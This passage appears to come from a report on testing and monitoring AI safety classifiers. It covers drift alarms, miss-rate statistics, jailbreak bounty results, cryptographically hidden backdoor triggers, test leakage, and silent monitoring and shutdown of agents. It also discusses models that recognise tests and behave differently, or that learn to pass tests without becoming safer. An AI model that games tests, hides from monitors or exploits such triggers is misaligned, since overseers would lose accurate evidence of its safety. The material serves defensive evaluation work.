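*D* = max |*F*ᵣₑ꜀ₑₙₜ(*x*) − *F*ᵣₑꜰₑᵣₑₙ꜀ₑ(*x*)|

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, *D*, which is near 0 if the two sets have similar distributions and 1 if they don't overlap. To choose the alarm threshold, Leong ran the software on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

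Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change with two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, for a total of 800 runs. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The alarm went off in all 800 runs, and Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, the alarm went off before the change or also went off on a matching stream without one. With the smaller window, a valid detection took about 40 prompts on average. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with one classifier and 86 with another, so an operator should set the alarm separately for each classifier.

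These results come from unusually large changes. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all of the old ones were harmless, so the alarm was detecting a change in the mix of prompts. Leong states that the experiment doesn't measure whether the alarm would detect a loss of accuracy.

In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the same alarm reliably detected the change only once it affected 20% of prompts. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts. Demands make up 0.001% of traffic in the invented service, so they could increase a thousandfold without reaching either level. A larger window would help, but not enough. Even with a full day's 10 million scores in each set, the usual 5% threshold for *D* is about 0.0006, so at least 6,000 exchanges would have to change to reach it.

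False alarms are also a problem, occurring in 2% to 10% of the harmless control streams, each 500 prompts long. A service with 10 million exchanges a day handles the equivalent of 20,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 400 false alarms a day. In a separate test with one classifier, switching to a more varied mix of harmless prompts raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%.

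A drift alarm therefore works best for detecting changes that affect a large share of scores, such as a new group of customers or an update to the guarded model. It is a poor way to find a few new attackers among millions of users.

### Recalibrating the threshold

After an alarm, the operator may want to recalibrate the classifier's own threshold, most simply by restoring the old flag rate. For example, if an update lowers every score by 10%, changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.54 restores the previous decisions. But if the flag rate has risen because more people are attacking the system, restoring the old rate means raising the threshold and letting more attacks through. Someone has to read a sample of the new flags first to find out why the rate changed.

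Leong tested a more elaborate method that lets the classifier defer when it is uncertain. For each prompt, the method produces a set of plausible labels, and the system defers if the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless" or neither. The method uses labeled examples to calibrate these sets so that they include the correct label 90% of the time. After an alarm, it gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the new traffic.

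With one classifier, paraphrased requests reduced the share of sets containing the correct label from 91% to about 40%, and reweighting raised it to about 79%. With the other three, nearly all the weights fell to the same minimum value, so reweighting had almost no effect, and the method gave no warning. Compressing the data before computing the weights largely solved this problem for two of the classifiers on the jailbreak collection. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so it is hard to predict how the method would perform on real traffic. An operator who uses it should check the weights as well as the final threshold.

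### When the guarded model changes

Recalibration can't help if the classifier no longer gives harmful texts higher scores than harmless ones. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined how this could happen when a developer updates a model but keeps the old classifier. Much as a probe uses activations, the paper's classifiers used embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts.

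The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update, without retraining the classifiers.

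A perturbation of size 0.02 reduced the classifiers' ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, about the level of random guessing. Their mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 80%. An operator who looked only at confidence might have thought the classifiers were still working.

A drift alarm would probably have gone off, since a fall from 0.85 to 0.73 is easy to detect across thousands of comments. But it couldn't have shown whether the classifiers had become inaccurate or users had started writing about something else. The operator needs texts with known labels to tell these apart. Sahoo and colleagues recommend labeled tests and retraining with every model update.

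The study is weaker evidence about how often real updates break classifiers. The researchers caution that real updates may change embeddings differently from their noise. The noise may also have been much larger than it sounds. They describe a size of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. But their main formula adds independent noise to each dimension, and with 896 dimensions its total length would be about

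0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

relative to an embedding of length 1. That would turn the embedding by about 30 degrees. It is less surprising that a classifier fails after a change of that size.

Even so, running a labeled test set through an updated model before release takes little effort, and an operator with a probe like that of Cunningham and colleagues has a clear reason to do it. People who rely mainly on real traffic still need some test cases, because while they wait for misses to appear after an update, users are left with a classifier that might be broken.

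### Privacy and retention

Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy in a way that testing with invented cases does not. With random sampling in the invented service, reviewers would read about a million private exchanges for every miss they found, compared with about 600 using the second classifier. An operator can further reduce the intrusion by removing names and other personal details, or by having a model do the first review so that people read only the cases it can't settle.

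The operator also has to keep the exchanges long enough to examine them. The policy behind Anthropic's 2025 plan mentioned "any necessary retention of logs" for monitoring and historical analysis. If an operator deletes logs after 30 days and learns of a jailbreak 45 days after someone first used it, the logs from the first 15 days are already gone, and they may have included the most serious cases. Anthropic could search the contractor platforms' traffic after the eleven-month gap only because it had kept the transcripts.

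Keeping everything indefinitely would make later searches easier but create a large store of private conversations that someone could steal or misuse. As a compromise, the operator could run the second classifier before deletion and keep only high-scoring exchanges and a small random sample for longer. The operator could then search the sample for newly suspected kinds of misuse, although it would seldom contain any given rare kind.

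Some business customers' contracts require the operator to delete their exchanges almost immediately. The operator may be able to score these exchanges as they pass through, but reviewers can't read the flagged ones afterwards. Attackers who know this might prefer such accounts, so the miss rate there may differ from the rate in logged traffic. For these accounts, test cases sent through the live layer may be the only direct evidence that the classifier works.

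## What a passed test shows about a learned classifier

An operator that has to delete its customers' exchanges may have only test cases as evidence. How much it can conclude from them depends on what a passed test shows about a component that learned its behavior from examples. This is the first of the two questions that divide the four views.

A classifier that blocks a test case will almost certainly block the same text next week if nobody has changed anything, but real users will send other texts.

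### No written rule and no list of faults

An engineer can read a fixed software rule, such as the one that stopped Dispach's agents from changing certain settings, and work out what it will refuse. Nobody can do this with a learned classifier, because its score comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training, and no single number defines which requests count as harmful.

Even a probe is hard to interpret, although its score is little more than a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe that takes 4,096 activations from each of a model's 46 layers, about 188,000 in all. An engineer could inspect every weight and still not know which requests the probe would miss, because most of the activations have no known meaning.

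Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, make a similar point about Llama Guard, Meta's openly available safety classifier. They argue that its reliability isn't guaranteed because its verdicts depend on how well a language model understands the categories. They also see no valid justification for the common practice of setting a threshold on a toxicity score.

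Programmers can't test ordinary software on every input, so they measure what share of its code their tests run. Researchers have tried a similar measure for neural networks, counting how many artificial neurons the tests activate. But Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for vehicles and drones, that activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. They would rather measure how many relevant situations and known hazards the tests include, with extra tests near the limits of safe operation. For a vehicle, testers can list pedestrians, junctions and kinds of weather. A chatbot's operator can list subjects and languages in the same way, but can't list every way a user might word a request.

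### Where the proof-test formula stops working

The engineers' formula for the average probability of failure on demand makes several assumptions that fit broken connections much better than misclassifications.

| Assumption | Broken connection | Kind of request the classifier can't recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Faults start at random times | Roughly, though many follow a change | No, the weakness is often there from the first day |
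| The tester can estimate coverage | Roughly | No accepted method |
| A repair makes the device as good as new | Usually | Not necessarily, since retraining can change other decisions |
| Demands arrive independently of faults | Often | Not if attackers look for the weakness |

The formula needs a rate λ at which faults occur, but a weakness that a classifier has always had didn't occur at any particular time. Running the same test set every day will reveal the weakness on the first day if the set includes the affected kind of request, and otherwise won't reveal it at all.

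If a test reveals the weakness, retraining may fix it but make the classifier worse at something else. The operator then has a new component to test, whereas an engineer who replaces a seized valve can just restart the test interval.

The formula still works when a classifier is missing or a stop acts too late, because these faults affect nearly every demand on a route, however users word it.

Probability is also useful for errors of judgment, but the randomness is in which request comes next rather than in when the device breaks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines a system's failure probability this way, as the chance that it fails on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile, the mix of demands it meets in use.

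### What 300 passes show

Let *p* be the classifier's miss rate, and suppose the tester draws *n* test cases independently from the operational profile. The chance that the classifier blocks all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is approximately the bound that also applies to samples of real traffic,

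3/*n*

so 300 passes give an upper bound of 1%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound falls slowly, and showing a miss rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 passes.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact version of this formula to choose the size of a test. The classifiers estimate the ages of customers at self-checkout tills, where a miss means selling a restricted item to a child. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%, a tester needs 598 passes with no misses. For a rate below 0.2%, the tester needs 1,497. The researchers treat these numbers as a rule of thumb, because a real classifier doesn't have the same chance of failing on every input.

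They also choose the threshold after the test, setting it just high enough to catch every child in the test set. They acknowledge that this can make a classifier look more reliable than it is. In one simulation, the threshold was an estimated age of 26.9 with 600 children but 25.1 with a different 1,500, because the smaller group included one child with an unusually high estimate. An AI developer who lowers a threshold until the classifier blocks all 300 test cases has guaranteed that it will pass. The developer should choose the threshold with one set of cases and test it with another.

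A clean result also depends on how carefully the tester looked for misses. Medical researchers use the same 3/*n* rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. If the grader of a classifier test overlooks harmful answers, the classifier may appear to have missed none.

A classifier can pass every harmful case by blocking everything. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) gave language models commands for industrial machines, but not the machines' current state, and asked whether to allow each command. The correct answer was to refuse in 33 of the 50 cases. Two of the models could not tell the cases apart, but one scored 66% because it always refused, and the other scored 34% because it always allowed the command.

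The researchers avoided this problem by pairing a safe case with an unsafe one and giving credit only if the model got both right. Both models then scored zero out of 15. An operator that already sends a harmless request with each harmful one could score the pairs the same way.

### Noticing a decline

An operator may care less about the exact miss rate than about whether the classifier has gotten worse. Suppose it normally catches 99% of demands, and the operator wants to detect a drop to 95%. The operator draws 100 new test cases and raises an alarm if the classifier misses at least four.

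| Test cases | Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 99% | Chance of noticing a fall to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 100 | 4 or more | 2% | 74% |
| 300 | 8 or more | 1% | 98% |

With 100 cases and an alarm at four misses, any one test fails to detect about a quarter of such declines. Lowering the threshold to three misses detects more of them but causes four times as many false alarms. Using 300 cases reduces both missed declines and false alarms.

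The calculation assumes that the operator draws new cases for every test. If the operator reruns the same 100 cases on an unchanged classifier, the results will normally be identical, so 30 daily passes show little more than one pass about how well it classifies. An operator can keep a fixed set for comparing versions and use new cases to estimate the miss rate.

### Test cases that resemble one another

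Software tends to fail on groups of related inputs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the term "failure region" for the set of inputs on which a system fails. A sequence of similar test cases may enter this region and produce several failures in a row, or stay outside it and produce none.

Their model has two parameters: the overall failure rate *x*, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. (This λ is different from the one in the proof-test formula.) The chance of *n* passes in a row is

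(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the requests it should flag. If 300 test cases are independent, its chance of passing all of them is about one in five million. But if the cases come in runs of similar requests, so that a miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of passing all 300 is about 20%. A tester who saw the classifier pass and assumed independence would conclude that its miss rate was below 1%, when it was actually 5%.

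The results of generated test cases can easily be correlated. Suppose a language model rewrites ten harmful requests in 30 ways each. If the classifier treats all versions of a request alike, the 300 cases give only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. Operators should report how many original requests their test cases came from.

In Salako and Zhao's method, the assessor states how much they doubt that the tests are independent, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those doubts. The assessor doesn't need to know how strongly the results depend on one another. Salako and Zhao applied the method to the example of a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

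### Demands that attackers choose

Both the 3/*n* bound and the alarm calculation apply only if real demands resemble the test cases. Suppose an operator expects 90% of demands to concern biology and 10% to concern cyberattacks, and tests the classifier on 270 biology and 30 cyber cases without a miss. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure probability for each kind of demand as 1/(*t* + 2) after *t* tests, then weights it by that kind's share of demands. This gives

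0.9 × 1/272 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.64%

If cyberattacks later make up half of all demands, the same test results give an estimate of 1.7%. The estimate is higher because the operator has much less evidence about the demands the classifier now receives, not because the classifier has become worse at either subject. Another 77 cyber cases without a miss would bring the estimate back to 0.64%.

An attacker can send a very different mix of requests from the tester's. Suppose a classifier misses one kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of the tester's mix, and catches everything else. It has a 74% chance of catching all 300 requests in a random sample from that mix. The tester would then conclude that the miss rate is below 1%, which is correct for that mix. But an attacker who discovered this kind of request could send only that kind, and the classifier would miss every one.

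Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 300 attempts would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Operators can make this harder by limiting attempts or suspending accounts.

### What 1,736 hours of attacks show

Attackers don't choose requests at random, so developers pay people to attack their systems. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a method that got detailed answers. The researchers used language models to score each answer against one from an unprotected model, and an answer succeeded if it earned at least half as many points. They recorded a serious vulnerability when one method worked on more than five of the eight questions.

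In 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, participants found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method worked on all eight questions. This is strong evidence that people with similar skills and incentives would find the system hard to beat. A random set of test cases, however large, could not have shown this.

This result is weaker evidence that the final system is better than the earlier two-stage system. Participants had found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system. At the same rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced one serious vulnerability or none nearly half the time. The evidence of improvement over the first-generation system is more convincing, because that system's higher rate would have produced one or none only about 12% of the time.

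The earlier two-stage system also shows how a passed test can mislead. Nobody in the bounty program found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system may have a similar weakness that its testers didn't find. The program also covered only weapons questions, so its results are weak evidence about other kinds of misuse. Language models graded the answers, and their errors could have affected the count.

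These programs are expensive, so developers use fixed sets of synthetic cases for most day-to-day decisions. Cunningham and colleagues' warning about overfitting applies even if nobody trains the classifier on those cases. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 300 cases, and each version catches 95% of demands. If their errors are independent, the top-scoring version will score about 97% on average. The developer might choose it and report a gain of two percentage points, although it is no better than the others.

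Human attackers aren't limited to cases the developer has collected. They can learn from each refusal, spend days on an approach that seems promising, and draw on knowledge the developer's staff may lack. But the 30 hours measure how hard it was to find one weakness, and unlike the results of a random test, they can't be converted into a miss rate.

### The case against relying on tests

Some researchers think that no amount of testing can justify high confidence in an AI system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers hired by a developer can miss a serious weakness that outsiders may be better at finding. They point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

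In the worst case, someone has tampered with a model so that it behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that such a trigger can be cryptographically hard to detect. If the trigger were a random string of 20 letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it. A safety classifier with this flaw could catch every ordinary demand and still fail whenever the person who planted the trigger used it. Operators can't expect to find the flaw by testing, so they have to prevent it by controlling who can change the training data and the model.

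Dalrymple and colleagues also object that test results depend on conditions staying the same. They give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The 95% upper bound would be three failures per million miles. Neither figure would still apply if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars once they were used to them.

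They propose proving safety mathematically instead. This requires a model of how the system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks a proof that the system stays within them. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

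Dalrymple and colleagues' criticism of testing is convincing, but their alternative is hard to apply to a chatbot's safety classifier because nobody has a mathematical definition of a request that would help someone make a weapon. They accept that harm is difficult to define formally. Dong and colleagues suggest the more limited goal of proving that a safeguard resists all changes to an input up to a certain size. Such a proof could cover a few altered characters, but someone can reword a question completely without changing its meaning.

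For now, operators have to decide how to use classifiers that nobody can prove safe. The critics' argument is a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee, but a much weaker reason to reduce testing.

### Reading the model's activations

An ordinary test shows only what a system does with the particular texts tested. Probes give some information about what happens inside the guarded model. If the model's activations represent a request as dangerous, a probe may detect this even when the wording is unfamiliar.

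In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this on prompts about biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested them on about 6,500 harmful ones, including some from people who had attacked another system. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer did better still, slightly outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size.

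The people who wrote those attacks didn't know about the probes, so they weren't trying to evade them. The researchers caution that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is trying to influence. The results show that probes can recognise existing attacks, but don't show whether they can withstand new ones.

The later bounty program partly answers this concern. Exchanges that the final system's probe doesn't escalate never reach the second stage, so a weak probe would have let harmful answers through. Participants found only one serious vulnerability, which suggests the probe was fairly robust. But the probe only had to escalate suspicious exchanges, not make the final decision, so the program doesn't show how well a probe would work alone.

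In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either did alone. They chose the weight for each using the same exchanges on which they reported the results, which could have exaggerated the benefit. Equal weights worked nearly as well, though, so choosing the weights this way probably made little difference.

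An operator who uses a probe still needs test cases, because the probe is also a learned component, and a high score shows only that the activations resemble those of harmful examples in its training data. The probe gives the operator a second source of evidence, with partly different errors that the operator still has to identify.

### Simple rules around the classifier

Another response is to accept that nobody can fully check the learned component, and to limit what it can do when it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller normally runs the vehicle. A monitor checks whether that controller's actions stay within safe limits, and a simpler controller takes over if they don't. Engineers can verify the simpler controller because it only has to do something like brake or hover.

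An AI operator can build something similar to a valve from ordinary code. A rule could stop an answer if the classifier returns no score, restrict a model to approved accounts, or prevent an agent from contacting addresses that aren't on a list. Engineers can read these rules and test each branch, and a passed test is nearly as good evidence that the rule will work next time as it is for a valve.

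Dong and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, with learned components handling common cases, which have plenty of training data, and written rules handling rare ones. But someone has to think of a rare case before writing a rule for it, and the most worrying misses are those nobody has thought of.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a vehicle's safety rule may be correct and still fail if the learned part of the system leaves a pedestrian out of the description of the scene that the rule relies on. A rule that blocks an answer "if the subject is biological weapons" has the same weakness, because a learned classifier has to identify the subject.

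Taukoor and colleagues' experiment shows where rules can work well. The same command to speed up a machine may be safe when a protective light beam is clear and dangerous when someone has interrupted it, so a filter that receives only the command can't reliably tell the two cases apart, however well its developers train it. Given the rules and the machine's state, the best of the four language models got 13 of 15 pairs right, while another got none. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15. This shows that the rules and the state contained enough information, but it doesn't independently confirm that the program is safe, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct.

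Rules are more promising for agents than for chatbots. An operator can check whether an agent is about to delete a file or send a payment, because software records these actions precisely. A learned classifier still has to judge whether a chatbot's explanation of chemistry would help someone make a weapon, because no comparable record shows this.

### How test results expire

A test result applies to the classifier version, threshold and guarded model used in the test. When any of these changes, the operator has to decide which results still hold. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a continuous assurance case, a record that links each safety claim to its evidence and to the conditions that evidence depends on. If an engineer replaces a component and shows that the new one meets its requirements, only the claims that depend on that component need new tests.

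Earlier evidence that a separate text classifier blocks certain answers would still hold after an update to the guarded model. But the updated model may write different kinds of answers, so the operator would need new evidence about how often the classifier misses them. A probe would need new tests even on the old answers, because the update would change its inputs, much as they changed in the study that added noise to embeddings.

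Models that learn while in use would make this much harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant could gradually learn to refuse less often, even if nobody attacked it or decided to change it. An evaluation from six months earlier would then describe a different model.

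Testing such a model continuously might not solve the problem, because it could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift from its tested version before someone has to evaluate it again, and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. A safety classifier with fixed weights already provides some of this separation. A probe provides less, because it depends on activations that would change as the model learned.

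The initiative wrote in January 2026 that learning of this kind had not yet reached frontier models on a large scale, so most operators can still test a fixed version before releasing it. But even a fixed system's test results can become outdated as attackers learn. Thirty hours of work by bounty program participants may be a poor guide to how long the same attack would take with better tools a year later.

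### Evidence that could settle the dispute

People disagree about whether to trust modest test sets, and operators could test this. An operator would record each classifier version's score on a fixed set of test cases before release, then search for its misses in real traffic, using the same effort for every version. If versions with higher scores consistently had lower miss rates, the test set would be useful for judging new versions. If versions with similar scores had very different miss rates, the operator would have to rely more on real traffic and human attackers.

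Cunningham and colleagues' results are weak evidence that test scores can predict how vulnerable a system will be. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked best on recorded attacks, and the system that used this combination later had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities. But this is only one comparison, and the difference from the previous system could easily be due to chance.

A single operator could collect better evidence fairly quickly by comparing the test scores of several classifier versions with their later misses. With five versions, the scores would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them correctly by luck. Making the same comparison separately for each subject and language would show where the test set was least reliable.

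However, later misses found by people attacking version three would make it look worse than versions those people never tried to beat, because those attacks all beat version three. A fairer comparison would run copies of all five versions on attacks developed against a different system, such as another company's. This would show how well test scores predict performance on unfamiliar attacks. To learn whether the scores also predict resistance to people who target the classifier directly, the operator would have to assign a separate group of attackers to each version and give every group the same time and rewards.

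## Whether testing weakens the protection it checks

The four views also differ on whether testing weakens the protection it checks. To compare versions fairly, for example, an operator would have to give several groups of attackers a classifier to work on, and any group could leak what it learned. The possible harms range from stolen passwords to tired reviewers, and some are much easier to prevent than others.

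### Stolen or misused test access

A tester's account is worth stealing only if it can do something an ordinary customer's account can't, so how much a thief would gain depends on the testing method.

| Access | What a thief could do with it | A way to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test account on the live path | Little more than any customer | Give the account no exemptions |
| The stop that receives missed answers | Read harmful answers | Delete each answer as soon as a program has scored it |
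| Endpoint for a copy | Learn what the classifier blocks, without risking suspension | Limit the number of calls, and return scores only to testers who need them |
| Bypassed route | Use the model without that layer | Set an expiry date and accept only known machines |
| Logs of real traffic | Read private conversations | Open single exchanges to reviewers, not the whole log |

Each tester should have separate credentials, so the operator can cancel one set without interrupting the other testers. Each set should also have a narrow scope, such as 300 requests on one route until Friday.

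The operator also needs a log that testers can't edit. Suppose the testers' own records list 300 requests but the log has 340 under their credentials. The other 40 could be harmless retries or requests sent with stolen credentials, and someone has to explain them. Comparing the text of the requests as well as the totals would catch a thief who sent requests in place of planned ones.

According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased model parameters, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. These checks are useful, but test access can be dangerous even when it doesn't include the parameters. For example, the contractors who reached Mythos Preview used an API key and never had its parameters.

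### Keeping protection outside the test

When testers relax a safeguard, something else has to prevent harm. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) recommends placing the remaining protection outside what is being tested. In Lu's design, an AI agent works in a sandbox where evaluators can relax selected safeguards, while a second boundary around the sandbox stays fully in force. Neither the agent under test nor any agent helping with the evaluation can change the outer controls.

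Lu writes about test environments, but an operator can apply the same rule to a bypass in a public service. An engineer who suspends an output classifier on a closed route can leave the network restrictions and the stop in place, controlled by a different system.

Lu also proposes an independent verifier, which checks whether a control has worked. After a shutdown, for example, the verifier looks for running programs and pending tasks and confirms that the agent's access permissions no longer work. It doesn't have to understand what the agent was trying to do, because checking a specific safety condition can be much easier than solving the agent's task. The software that carried out the shutdown can't change the verifier's criteria or records.

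After a bypass ends, a verifier could check that the classifier is running, that it blocks a known test case, and that the temporary credentials no longer work. This would be more reliable than asking the engineer who ended the bypass. But Lu cautions that a successful check confirms only the conditions checked, and that a new check is needed if the relevant settings change. A verifier that checked only Anthropic's public API would have missed the gap on the contractor platforms.

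Tests of agents can also leave behind work that the agent set up before the monitor raised an alert, such as a scheduled task, saved instructions or work passed to another agent. Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown, in which a controller consults a protected record of everything the agent started, then cancels tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. The order of these steps can matter. If a program is set to start when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, the controller has to disable that program before it stops the agent.

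Shutting down an agent cannot undo a change it has already made to another organisation's system. Testing an agent's monitor on the live path is therefore harder to justify than testing a chatbot's classifier, because the operator can delete a chatbot's harmful answer before anyone reads it.

In Lu's design, several supervisors, human or AI, can assess a risky action before the agent takes it. They may use different models or examine different dangers. Lu doesn't treat their agreement as proof of safety because they may all rely on the same wrong information, just as two classifiers can share blind spots.

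### Test cases that end up in training

Developers often train new classifiers on examples from their logs. Test cases sent through the live classifier end up in those logs, and any that it blocked may look like good training examples. The next version may then learn the test cases themselves, in which case the operator's test results will improve faster than the protection.

Suppose half of a test set has leaked in this way. If the classifier catches all of the leaked cases but only 90% of the others, it will block 95% of the set. The operator will estimate a miss rate of 5% when the rate on unfamiliar cases is 10%.

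To protect a test, developers usually hold out a set of cases that they never use for training or for choosing a threshold. The test system has a list of its own cases, so it can remove them from the logs before anyone collects training data. It should also remove close paraphrases, because a classifier can learn a case from a reworded version.

Rotating the test cases limits the damage if this fails. An operator with 300 cases might replace the oldest 75 each month, so that no case stays in use for more than four months. The operator can compare results on the other 225 with the previous month's, and developers can train on the retired cases.

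An operator can also test for leakage. The same people write 600 cases at the same time, and a program randomly chooses 300 to use and 300 to lock away. A year later, the operator runs the current classifier on both halves. If it blocks 98% of the cases in use but 93% of the locked ones, leakage is the likely cause, because chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The random split is important because cases written a year later might be harder, which could also explain the gap.

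Leakage is a reason to manage test cases carefully, but it is a weak reason to avoid live tests, because cases used only on a copy can leak too. Someone might leave them in a shared folder, or a developer might look at the failures and add similar examples to the training data.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Developers have reported in system cards, the documents they publish about new models, that models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. Counting these remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, since a model could recognise one without mentioning it.

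If a chatbot recognises a test, it will probably refuse, which leaves the output classifier untested. An agent may instead behave well because it has recognised the test, which can mislead the operator into concluding that the monitor has little to catch. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Mythos 5 concluded that a real target was part of a simulation.

A monitor that is a language model can make similar errors. It might flag an artificial test case because the case resembles attacks in its training data, which would lead the operator to overestimate the monitor. It might also fail to flag the case because it looks like a test, and the operator would then underestimate the monitor.

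To reduce this, Lu recommends silent monitoring. The monitor records the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It never questions the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or writes findings where the agent could read them. The findings go only to people and to the controls that can stop the run.

An offline monitor on a public service can run silently, but a blocking classifier can't be completely silent, because an agent can notice that its action failed. Silence also has a drawback, since the findings don't directly correct the agent's behavior. In a contained test, Lu would sometimes let an agent continue after it escaped an inner sandbox, to see what it did next. On a live system, the controls should stop it at once. Lu also accepts that an agent may recognize silent monitoring, so the controls have to work even if the agent tries to avoid detection.

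Silent monitoring conceals the monitor, but an unrealistic test case can still be recognizable as a test. To avoid this, operators need unannounced tests that resemble ordinary traffic and arrive at unpredictable times.

An operator can check how realistic the test cases are by mixing 100 of them with 100 real demands from past traffic and asking a separate model to tell them apart. Guessing would classify about 100 of the 200 correctly. A score of 115 or more would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, so it would suggest that the model can distinguish the tests from real demands. The comparison has to use real demands rather than ordinary traffic, because otherwise the harmful content alone would identify the tests. A service with few confirmed demands would need time to collect more first.

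### Real alarms mistaken for drills

Every test alert takes up a reviewer's time. Five test alerts in a week with 50 real ones add about 10% to the work. That may be worthwhile if the tests keep reviewers attentive, as the experiments with letters suggest they might.

Drills are a bigger problem for serious alerts because real ones are so rare. Suppose a company has three serious incidents a year and runs 50 unannounced drills. A reviewer who assumed that every serious alert was a drill would be right 94% of the time. Cutting the number of drills to 12 would only reduce this to 80%, so running fewer drills doesn't solve the problem. Reviewers need a firm rule to treat every alert as real until told otherwise, and they should learn that it was a drill only after they have made their decision.

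An announced drill avoids some of these difficulties. Staff can practise a rare procedure, find out that a phone number is out of date, and ask questions without fear of doing damage. But everyone is expecting the alert, so the drill doesn't show whether anyone would notice it on a busy night.

An unannounced drill can show how reviewers respond to alerts, but it can also cause harm. A reviewer who believes an alert may suspend a customer's account, shut down a route or call the police. At least one person on duty should therefore know about the drill and be able to stop such actions before they affect anyone outside the company. They should also know what to do if a real incident begins during the drill.

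A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that they will receive test alerts during the year without telling them when. This is fairer than complete secrecy and still measures how they respond to unexpected alerts. If their decisions on real alerts become slower or less accurate after the tests begin, the operator is running too many tests.

### Material that testers may not hold

An operator testing a safety layer can usually delete a harmful answer about weapons before anyone reads it. Deletion isn't enough for child sexual abuse imagery, because UK law makes it an offence to create such an image, including with AI. If the safety layer failed a realistic test, the test could produce an illegal image, even if it were deleted immediately.

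In November 2025, the UK government proposed a way around this. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing law either blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce such material or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did, so developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed. An earlier version of the bill already allowed ministers to authorise some tests for child abuse imagery. The amendments extended this to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other kinds of child abuse material, such as advice on grooming.

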